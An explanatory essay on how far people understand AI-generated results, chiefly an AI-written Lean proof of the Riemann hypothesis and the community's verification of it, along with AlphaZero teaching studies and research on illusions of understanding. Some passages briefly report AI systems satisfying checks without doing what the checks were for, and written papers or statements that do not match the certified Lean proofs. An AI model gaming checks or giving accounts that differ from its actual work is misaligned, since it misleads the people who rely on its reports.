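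The next stage kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't yet know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also required that patterns in AlphaZero's games describe a concept more accurately than patterns in human games do, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's continuation.

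| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12 for this average. That looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 seem to imply at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

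It's also unclear what caused the improvement. The puzzles differed in difficulty, and the researchers say the lesson may simply have encouraged players to look for strange moves. They had a good check on this for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when trained on examples of a concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The paper's main text describes no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group of equally strong players, trained on random positions, would have helped, although there are very few such players. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

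The scores also measure only whether players found the moves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still stand better. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. An obvious question to ask the player is whether the sacrifice would work if Black had left the pawn alone. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts, and some comments show a clear grasp of AlphaZero's plans, but the scores don't include them. The researchers admit that their own descriptions of the concepts may miss part of what makes them work. Some players may have learned something like Stuart's skill without being able to explain it to others.

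Transfer could be harder with other networks and in science. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read familiar human ideas, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. Chess also has fixed rules, whereas a powerful scientific AI could change the concepts that scientists use to describe the world, as Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem*. Then there might be no agreed set of puzzles on which to test the students.

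### Why confidence misleads

People tend to overrate their own understanding, so scientists' ratings of how well they understand a result may be too high, though collecting them would take far less work than any of the methods above. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiment, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

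People overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They overrate this knowledge more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The effect has held up well. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

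Part of the problem may be the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. A biologist who says she understands AlphaFold might mean that she can run it and read its confidence scores. People rate their understanding lower when asked explicitly about the mechanism, so a survey should at least word the question that way.

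Expertise doesn't reliably keep people from overestimating their understanding. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), more educated people judged their understanding of everyday matters accurately but overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study. This is a problem for surveys of scientists, which would mostly ask about those topics. Shiffrin and colleagues think that scientists generally overestimate their understanding, even of a tool as common as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They add that scientists overestimate it more when a model predicts well.

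Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat their explanations as provisional know this. He seems right that incompleteness alone is not an illusion. A scientist has an illusion of understanding when she thinks she can explain more than she can, and detecting it requires comparing her rating of her own understanding with her performance on a test. Heck recommends that scientists record their predictions before they see the data. Examiners could similarly ask for predictions about an experiment that nobody has done yet.

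Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply these findings to AI. They worry that scientists will trust AI tools as they trust expert colleagues, and mistake what the tools provide for their own understanding. They also describe two illusions that could affect a whole field. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they think the tools have no point of view, or represent every point of view, although the tools reflect their training data and developers. An exam on known results would not detect either illusion, because researchers could explain every result and still not notice which hypotheses and points of view were missing.

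Messeri and Crockett argue from earlier research and did not test scientists. A study of people learning with AI provides more direct evidence. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people did two learning tasks with different kinds of AI help. Those who used an ordinary assistant felt that they understood the material well but learned the least, so a survey of confidence alone would have made that assistant look good. Guided hints produced the most learning. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their test results most closely when they used a version built around "future-self explanations", although it was more demanding.

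Agreement between people, like confidence, is an unreliable sign that they are right. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read the reasoning that AI models had written out before answering, and tried to say which steps depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Even when a large majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time. These questions were about how the model had really reached its answer, which is harder to see than whether an argument is valid, but the results still show that examiners shouldn't assume the most popular answer is correct.

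### Whom to test, and with what help

Whom to test depends on what the examiner wants to know. Testing the researchers who produced a result shows whether anyone understands it, and testing other specialists shows whether that understanding has spread. New doctoral students are the best group to test for whether it is being passed on. If the result is a drug or a bridge design, it may matter most whether the doctors or engineers who use it know when it could fail.

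To learn about a whole field, an examiner has to sample both results and people. If she asks only about famous theorems, she will probably overestimate understanding, since these get the most lectures and explanations. It would be better to list the results the field accepted in a given year and draw some at random. She could then draw people at random from those who have recently published in the field, perhaps with extra places for newcomers, who have few papers. Volunteers are a poor substitute because people who expect to do badly can stay away. People drawn at random can also refuse for that reason, so she should report how many do. She needs more results and people if the scores vary widely.

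Testing people one at a time could make a healthy field look worse than it is. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that individual understanding is full of gaps, perhaps even among scientists, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. An examiner can allow for this by testing people alone first and then letting them consult colleagues, as the specialists do in the better of Boyd's two garages.

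It is harder to decide whether to allow AI in the exam. Barman and colleagues want their benchmark to test people both alone and with AI models. Testing them together measures what they can achieve jointly but, as with the graduate student and her review article, may reveal little about what the person understands.

Reusing the same exam can also miss an AI system's misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exams cover only a tiny fraction of possible questions about a concept. They work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways, and examiners can choose questions that catch them. An AI system may misunderstand in ways that no person does and still pass. A person who copies its answers could therefore score well, even though both would fail if the questions targeted the AI's mistakes.

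A sensible test would have each candidate answer a random half of the questions with AI and the other half without it. The difference in scores would show how much they currently depend on AI, but not whether using it has made them worse at working alone. Learning from AI before the exam is fine, and the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero before attempting the new puzzles alone. Even ordinary software needs some thought. A calculator is harmless in the primes exam, but anyone who can write the argument in Lean could use a proof checker to find the planted error.

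A proof checker such as Lean is more useful to the examiner. If an AI system has written a proof that nobody can yet explain, there may be no expert who can write good questions about it. But an examiner can alter one step of the Lean version, confirm that Lean rejects it, and make the same change in a version written for human readers. She would know that the altered step no longer follows as written, although it might still be true for another reason. Mathematicians could then try to find the altered step without the AI's help, even if the examiner couldn't have found it herself.

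## What happens when a proof is certified before anyone can explain it?

Examiners now have a real case of a proof that Lean accepts and nobody can explain. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, made their proof public on 20 November 2026. The Lean community certified it the next day, but two weeks later mathematicians were still trying to work out how the proof works.

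### The theorem and the release

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians can predict roughly how many to expect up to any point. The Riemann hypothesis is that the primes never stray too far from this expected pattern, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The exact statement uses the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

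ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers s = a + bi, where a is the real part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly ½. A zero anywhere else would make the primes less regular. For example, if one had real part 0.6, the number of primes up to x would sometimes differ from the predicted number by very roughly x^0.6, instead of x^0.5. When x is ten billion, that is a difference of a million instead of 100,000.

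Alpöge's release also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These functions describe how the primes divide among sequences such as 4k + 1 and 4k + 3.

Yates points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Those theorems now hold without the "if", and nobody had to understand the new proof for that to happen. This is a fair point for the view that reliable results are enough.

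Alpöge published no paper with the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI in science. Alpöge, the proof's human author, had guided the early work but said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the finished argument, so even he would probably have failed a full exam on it.

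### Four questions for any Lean proof

Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained how to read the claim that a computer has checked a proof. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), appeared on his blog, Xena. He thinks Lean code is important evidence, but that people need to run some tests first if an AI system wrote it. AI systems sometimes satisfy a check without doing what the check was for, and Lean itself had recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Buzzard asks four questions:

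1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, or has someone changed a definition along the way?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step?

Software can do most of the checking, but only a person can compare a formal statement with what mathematicians mean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows why by removing clauses from the statements in Alpöge's release. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has to exclude the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, or it would be false and nobody could prove it. A clause that excludes too much is more dangerous, because the statement could then be true and provable but worthless.

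Some exclusions look suspicious but are correct, and a reader has to know some number theory to see that. Two of the statements about Dirichlet L-functions use a strict inequality that leaves out some zeros, including a whole column of them with real part 0. This is right because the generalized Riemann hypothesis is only about zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1.

### A certificate within a day

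On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's wording. Dozens of people had compiled the code. The community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

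The raw proof was exported to a file that could not run any code, then given to several checkers written in different programming languages to rule out a kernel bug. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

The communities' statement mentions only the Riemann hypothesis, but individual mathematicians also checked the generalized version. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, explains why the release's five theorems correctly express the intended results, and found that they rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda reported no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on. Sutherland, at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nanoda took less than 28 minutes.

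Claude wrote the proof, and both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This overlap matters little because the checkers are ordinary programs that return the same result no matter who or what runs them. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that others can repeat the checks.

These checks settle whether the theorem is true, but someone who ran all of them still couldn't say what idea makes the proof work, or whether the method would succeed for a wider class of functions. The Lean and Mathlib communities claimed no such understanding, and wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas.

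### How far the explanation has got

Readers quickly worked out the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by a group reading the code, divides the argument into 14 components and reduces them to three steps.

The last step is easy to explain. An equation known since Riemann's time pairs each zero at s with another at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would therefore be paired with one with real part 0.6, so it is enough to show that no zero has a real part above ½.

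The middle step links those zeros to the primes. A zero with real part above ½ would affect certain weighted sums over the primes. If those sums exceed their predicted values by no more than about the square root of x, over long enough stretches of numbers and arbitrarily far out, no such zero can exist. Mathematicians understand this sort of argument well, and the group checked it separately in Lean, assuming the bound on the sums.

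The hard part is proving the bound. The proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another, together with much of modern number theory. It seems that specialists can explain two of the three steps, and that they could already have explained both in October.

Rubinstein is trying to go further with a guide for the zeta function alone, in the style of classical number theory. The first version had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide works through the simplest case in full, but it reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. These hypotheses are a more useful measure of progress than the page count because they show what remains to be proved.

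On 24 November three mathematicians, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman, proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, for the generalized hypothesis. It has four goals, according to Torres (2026), in *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked*:

- bring the efforts to check and simplify the proof together in one place
- produce a proof that people can read
- sort out the related literature
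- study the new mathematics in the proof

The day after the proposal, a group at Anthropic posted a far shorter Lean version, which may make the readers' work easier.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The turnout is good evidence that mathematicians want an explanation, but it can't show whether they got one. Even an excellent lecture could cover only a small part of this proof. Weinreich (2026) observes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that explaining one ordinary paper fully to a sceptical audience often takes a graduate course.

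In early December mathematicians had an outline, a partial guide and an organised effort to produce the rest. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, while Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument quickly. Two weeks is too short to tell who is right, but explaining the proof is clearly taking far longer than checking it did.

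### A human proof of the same theorem

A proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis with almost the opposite strengths appeared on the same day as Alpöge's release. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had studied it for months and given extensive feedback, and Vakil wrote that it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing the proof.

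About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the proof with the help of AI models. When Torres summarised the case on 23 November, it was still a proposed proof with reported problems. Unless someone repairs or confirms it, the proof isn't a verified result, so it can't be an understood one either.

Masullo can presumably explain what each part of his argument is meant to do, and Conrad could question him about it. His proof might therefore score much higher than Alpöge's on a comprehension test, even if it turns out to be wrong, so testers need to check correctness separately.

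In this episode, readers using AI models seem to have found problems within hours that an expert had not found in months of reading. But Vakil didn't say how serious the problems were, and Conrad may have known about some of them. If cases like this become common, they would suggest that experts are worse at catching errors unaided than mathematicians have assumed, and that AI is more useful for finding them.

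### From a first proof to a textbook

"Verified" and "understood" are only two points on a longer road. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao starts from the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible. He then asks what would go wrong if mathematicians pursued only that, and keeps amending the goal until it has five stages:

1. **Generation.** Someone, or some system, finds a proof.
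2. **Verification.** Others confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Digestion and acceptance.** Other mathematicians absorb the result and use it in their own work.
5. **Canonicalisation.** Textbooks present the result in its natural general form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao writes that generating proofs was the only stage that was ever an explicit goal. This did little harm while the stages advanced at the same pace, since people who found a proof usually understood it and wanted to tell others. But AI speeds up the early stages most. In a recent test called First Proof, four AI systems were given ten unpublished research problems from mathematicians, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the problems. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem,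 while the referees' time was no cheaper than before.

Tao expects "proof indigestion", with proofs piling up before each stage because the previous stage has become faster. Some of this has already happened. A website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems has dozens of AI-generated proofs, including a substantial number that no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Several of the people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to judge them.

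A polished AI text may make hard steps look as easy as routine ones. A human author who struggled with a step tends to leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology, which show the reader where to slow down. Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers. If Tao is right that polish can hide difficulty, counting readable write-ups would overstate how many proofs people have understood.

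The stages can distinguish between results that a correctness check can't. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ordered three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how digested they were. One concerns the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The other two show "blowup", meaning that a smooth fluid flow can break down in a finite time, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity.

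| Result | Lean proof | What people could read on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations | Yes | A human-readable proof |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations | Yes | A paper with a broadly clear strategy that still needs a proper write-up |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Yes | No written proof |

Specialists could recognise the strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof before they had followed the details, because mathematicians had expected a proof along those lines. The proof builds an approximate solution on a computer, then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao's ranking is one expert's judgment on the first day, but a panel of specialists could place hundreds of results on his scale in the time it takes to write one good exam.

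Reaching the early stages too fast might hurt the later ones. Tao (2026) gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example in September. Engineers already simulate fluids well, and an answer would not have changed weather forecasting much, so its value lay mainly in what mathematicians would learn while finding it. He worried that a mostly AI-generated solution "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". It is too early to know whether this happened.

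AI could also help people digest proofs faster, but Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, doubts that they would gain much understanding this way. His example is the Jacobian conjecture, a century-old claim about when certain maps defined by polynomials can be reversed. An AI model disproved it in three or more dimensions with a counterexample that people can check by hand, though it is hard to see where it came from. Tao then published an explanation and disclosed that he was reporting thoughts he had obtained from AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He thinks people properly understand an argument only by writing it themselves.

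That seems too strong, since students have always learned proofs that other people wrote, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also seem to have learned something from a machine. But Weinreich is right that a published explanation doesn't show that its author understands it. This applies to Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with three AI systems. Questioning the author without the AI would test that understanding. Weinreich proposes something similar for journals. They would certify anyone who demonstrates authoritative understanding of a result as its "co-owner", even years after publication. The list of co-owners would be a useful indicator, although he admits that certifying them would take an immense amount of time.

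### Hundreds of results at once

The Riemann proof has a whole field's attention and, as Tao noted, a human author who can help explain it. Most AI results have neither. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres summarises. Buzzard counts 722 papers in the release, presumably because some results have more than one. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error.

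A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't verify its main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes Buzzard's finding that 290 of the theorems come with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that Christer Lech posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. For the other 250 or so theorems, the code might verify the main claim, but when Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically run his tests on them.

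On 24 October, Tao's blog announced oai-math-revised, a repository where specialists annotate and rewrite OpenAI's papers. Torres (2026), in *Simons Foundation AI math initiative, authorship disclosure norms, EditorCheck peer review audit*, describes it as a response to incomplete citations and unclear proofs. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many of the results anyone has explained. The project could produce one fairly easily by recording whether someone has revised each paper and whether a named person is willing to answer questions about its argument.

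### When the code and the paper disagree

A Lean proof and the written proof that accompanies it can contain different arguments, although readers will naturally assume they match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). As Torres reports, they found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes solution OpenAI announced on 8 September does not correspond to the written one. The same announcement led De Toffoli and Duede to ask, in *After Math* (2026), whether AI might "solve" mathematics as it is said to have solved chess.

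Euclid's theorem about primes shows how this can happen. Suppose a paper makes the mistake planted in the primes exam and assumes that the product of the first few primes, plus 1, must be prime. When an AI system translates the paper into Lean, Lean will reject that step. The system can then finish the proof using Euclid's real argument. Lean accepts the theorem, which is true, but the paper still contains the mistake.

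The mismatch between the paper and the certified proof doesn't make the theorem less certain, so it hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the result, but it matters a great deal for understanding because people learn from the paper. Students could study the written argument, repeat it perfectly in an exam and still be wrong about why the theorem holds. An examiner would have to compare the paper with the certified proof step by step before using it as an answer key.

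The statement proved in Lean can also differ from the one in the paper. On 24 November OpenAI posted a paper that settles how fast computers can multiply large square matrices (tables of numbers). Torres notes that the theorem in the paper allows methods that use division, while the Lean version covers only methods without it. The Lean proof doesn't close this gap, though specialists may find it easy to close.

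Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof that could differ from the code. The problem will return with every explanation people write, because Lean has certified only the code. The online guide to the proof's architecture deals with this sensibly by linking each step to the lines of Lean it describes.

### The four-colour theorem as a precedent

Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem was also too long for anyone to check by hand, but its strategy is simple. If some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one arrangement of neighbouring regions from a long list. For each arrangement, a computer showed that the whole map can be coloured with four colours if a certain smaller map can. The smaller map can, because it is smaller than the smallest map that needs five. The whole map therefore needs only four colours as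 well, which contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five.

Anyone who has followed this understands the plan and the computer's job in it, but not why all those arrangements behave as they do, beyond the fact that the computer tried each one. The Riemann proof is harder to understand at first because its code contains new ideas as well as long calculations, and people have had to look for the ideas behind the main bound after the proof was finished. But there is more hope of explaining it, since an argument built from theta lifts probably has an explanation, while a thousand checked cases may have none beyond the checking.

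People could explain the strategy of the four-colour proof as soon as it appeared in 1976, but they argued about whether to trust the computer. Formal verification came much later, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the theorem among the results that have it. With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first. Hales writes that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and unparalleled reliability. By that standard, having the formal proof first is an improvement, since nobody had to spend decades wondering whether the result was correct.

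The four-colour theorem is least helpful as a precedent for handling many such proofs at once. It was a rare exception, and mathematicians could argue about it for years while the rest of the subject went on as before. They can't give the same attention to hundreds of results that arrive in one month.

### Counting the backlog

The backlog is the number of results that people have verified but cannot yet explain. If a field verifies v results a month and explains e of them, the backlog after t months is

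backlog = starting backlog + (v − e) × t

Suppose an imaginary field starts with no backlog, verifies 60 results a month and explains 5.

| Months | Verified | Explained | Backlog | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 55 | 8% |
| 6 | 360 | 30 | 330 | 8% |
| 12 | 720 | 60 | 660 | 8% |
| 24 | 1,440 | 120 | 1,320 | 8% |

Suppose a field verifies 60 results a month and explains 5 of them. After a year, 660 results have no explanation. The share explained has stayed at 8% since the first month, so a field that published only this percentage would appear stable while its backlog grew by 55 a month. Doubling the rate of explanation to 10 a month would raise the share to 17%, but the backlog would still reach 600 in the first year. If the field stopped verifying new results after the first year and kept explaining 5 a month, it would need another 11 years to catch up.

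The share can also mislead in the other direction. If better AI doubled the number of verified results to 120 a month and people still explained 5, the share would fall to 4%, even though people would still explain 60 results a year. A falling share therefore doesn't show that people understand less than they used to, and a field should publish the number explained next to it.

A backlog of 660 may also be less serious than it sounds, because mathematicians will usually explain the most important results first. If the 60 they explained include every result that others build on, they could understand the field better than if they had explained 600 minor results and missed the central one. Reporting the backlog separately for the results that later papers use most would help show whether the important ones have been explained.

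The hardest part is deciding when a proof counts as explained. If it only has to reach Tao's exposition stage, a readable text is enough, and an AI system could write 660 such texts in a weekend. The standard could instead be his digestion stage, where other mathematicians are using the proof's ideas, but that might take years to show. The best compromise is probably to require that at least one named person can answer new questions about the proof without AI.

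An examiner could estimate the share of the 720 results that someone can explain by drawing 50 at random and looking for a person who can explain each one. If she found such people for 4 of them, her estimate would be 8%, and the true share would probably lie between about 3% and 19%. That range is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish this field from one whose members understand half of its proved results.

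## Can a proof's length and structure show how hard it is to understand?

Finding and questioning someone who can explain a proof could take days for each of the 50 results in that sample. A computer can measure 50 Lean files in far less time. If some property of the files predicted how hard people find the proofs, a field could estimate its backlog with little work. Researchers have measured the length of proofs, the earlier results they cite, the intermediate claims they contain and the number of fields they draw on.

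### The de Bruijn factor

The best-known measure of length is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn:

de Bruijn factor = length of the formal proof ÷ length of the human text

Early formal proofs often had a factor of around 4, but it can be far higher. In the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow guesses that the factor is very large in his own field, the theory of how hard problems are to compute. A reader replied that three recent AI-assisted formalisations in that field have factors of around 1,000. Another reader thinks that AI authorship affects the size of the code much more than the subject does. These are only blog comments, but if the second reader is right, a high factor may depend more on whether an AI wrote the code than on the mathematics.

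The length of the human proof can be just as uncertain. Estimates for the classification of finite simple groups differ by a factor of three. Assuming 40 lines a page, Axiom's Lean version could be anywhere from about 70 to about 215 times as long as the human proof.

An AI proof may have no human-written text at all. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called the 250,000-page figure for his Riemann proof a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Dividing the 17 million lines of Lean by 60,000 pages of 40 lines gives a factor of only 7, which looks reassuring only because the written version is also enormous.

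### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted two rewritten versions they had produced with Claude. The line counts below come from Dehaye's *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026) and a Chinese news report, Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026).

| Version of the Riemann proof | All lines | Code only |
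|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 million | – |
| After volunteers trimmed it | 13.7 million | – |
| Readable edition | 478,000 | about 300,000 |
| Compact edition | 113,000 | about 76,000 |

The compact edition has 76,000 lines, down from 17 million, which makes it about 220 times shorter, or about 155 times if comments and blank lines are counted in both versions. Rubinstein found that it proves exactly the same five theorems, and it passed all his checks the next day. So more than 99% of the original length had nothing to do with how hard the theorems are to prove. Alpöge had written that he went for length because he finds big numbers funny, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

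According to Jay, volunteers found that deleting all the code the final theorems never use would shorten the original proof by at most about 8%. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library lacked. A specialist who already knows those theories has much less to learn than the line count suggests.

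It's hard to say whether anyone understood the proof better after it was shortened. The new version is easier to work with, since it compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. But Dehaye, who used to do research on the zeta function, found it much shorter and still not elegant. Rubinstein's guide was written before the proof was shortened, so it can't show whether the change helped. Nobody seems to have tested readers on both versions, and those readers would have learned something from the first version before they read the second.

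Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) say in *ProofOptimizer* that excessive length makes formal proofs hard for people to comprehend, which is surely true at 17 million lines. But a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand. The edition that Sernau's group wrote for readers has about four times as much code as the compact one, along with explanations and a navigation guide.

Dehaye noticed that progress then nearly stopped. By 27 November volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, but it still had about 480,000 lines. He thinks the effort is stuck, though two days is a very short time to judge by. He thinks it needs a bigger step and suggests one based on an identity from the algebra of symmetric functions. Shortening the proof with a new mathematical idea would be better evidence of understanding than shortening the file by tidying it.

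### Euclid's proofs and the machine's

A proof's length doesn't show how its argument works, so other researchers look at what the proof cites. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and everything it was allowed to cite, but not Euclid's proof. The researchers then compared the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

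They used Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If Heath's proof cites three results and the AI's cites the same three plus five others, the similarity is 3/8, or about 0.38. The average similarity was about 0.37 between the Opus proofs and Heath's, and about 0.68 between pairs of Opus runs.

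Proofs by the same model are likely to be similar, but Li and colleagues found that proofs by different models were also generally closer to each other than to Heath's. A bigger weakness is that Heath's is the only human version in the study, and proofs by two human authors might not be very similar either.

The main difference is that the models return to first principles more often. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions, postulates and Euclid's general axioms, compared with 13% in Heath. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, established propositions made almost no difference. Some of the gap exists because Euclid often uses a definition without citing it. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Heath's argument at a different level of detail, and about 27% used a different argument.

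Different routes were more common for harder propositions. Their share in the Opus proofs rose from 10% where Heath's proof is shortest to 69% where it is longest. One example is Proposition 5.18: if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid proves this by contradiction from three earlier propositions, while the AI checks it directly from the definition of proportion. The two proofs have no citations in common.

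Li and colleagues suspect that this style makes AI proofs harder to read, because readers have to look further back in the *Elements* for the cited results. Opus's citations pointed back 111 places on average, compared with 86 for Heath's. They didn't test any readers, though, and Proposition 5.18 could be an exception. A student who has just learned the definition may well prefer the direct check to a proof by contradiction.

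The study also shows that simple measures can give conflicting results. Fable wrote the longest proofs, averaging 702 words to Heath's 314, but took a different route only 7% of the time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 375 words and took a different route 35% of the time. Fable's proofs should therefore be the hardest for someone used to Euclid if difficulty is judged by length, but the easiest if it is judged by route.

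### Intermediate claims

Formal proofs allow more exact measurements. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. He compared them with Mathlib, whose proofs people review and shorten before accepting them, and with two human-written research projects.

He concentrated on what logicians call cuts, which are intermediate claims that a proof establishes and then uses. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that one can always remove the cuts from a proof in standard logic by repeating the argument for each claim wherever the proof uses it. This can make the proof much longer. In 1984 George Boolos described an inference whose proof takes a few pages with intermediate claims but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

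In Aryal's measurements, a claim that the proof uses u times, and that takes p steps to prove, makes the proof shorter only if

(u − 1) × p > u + 1

A claim with a 20-step proof easily passes if the larger proof uses it three times, since 40 is more than 4, but a claim used only once can never pass because the left side of the inequality is zero.

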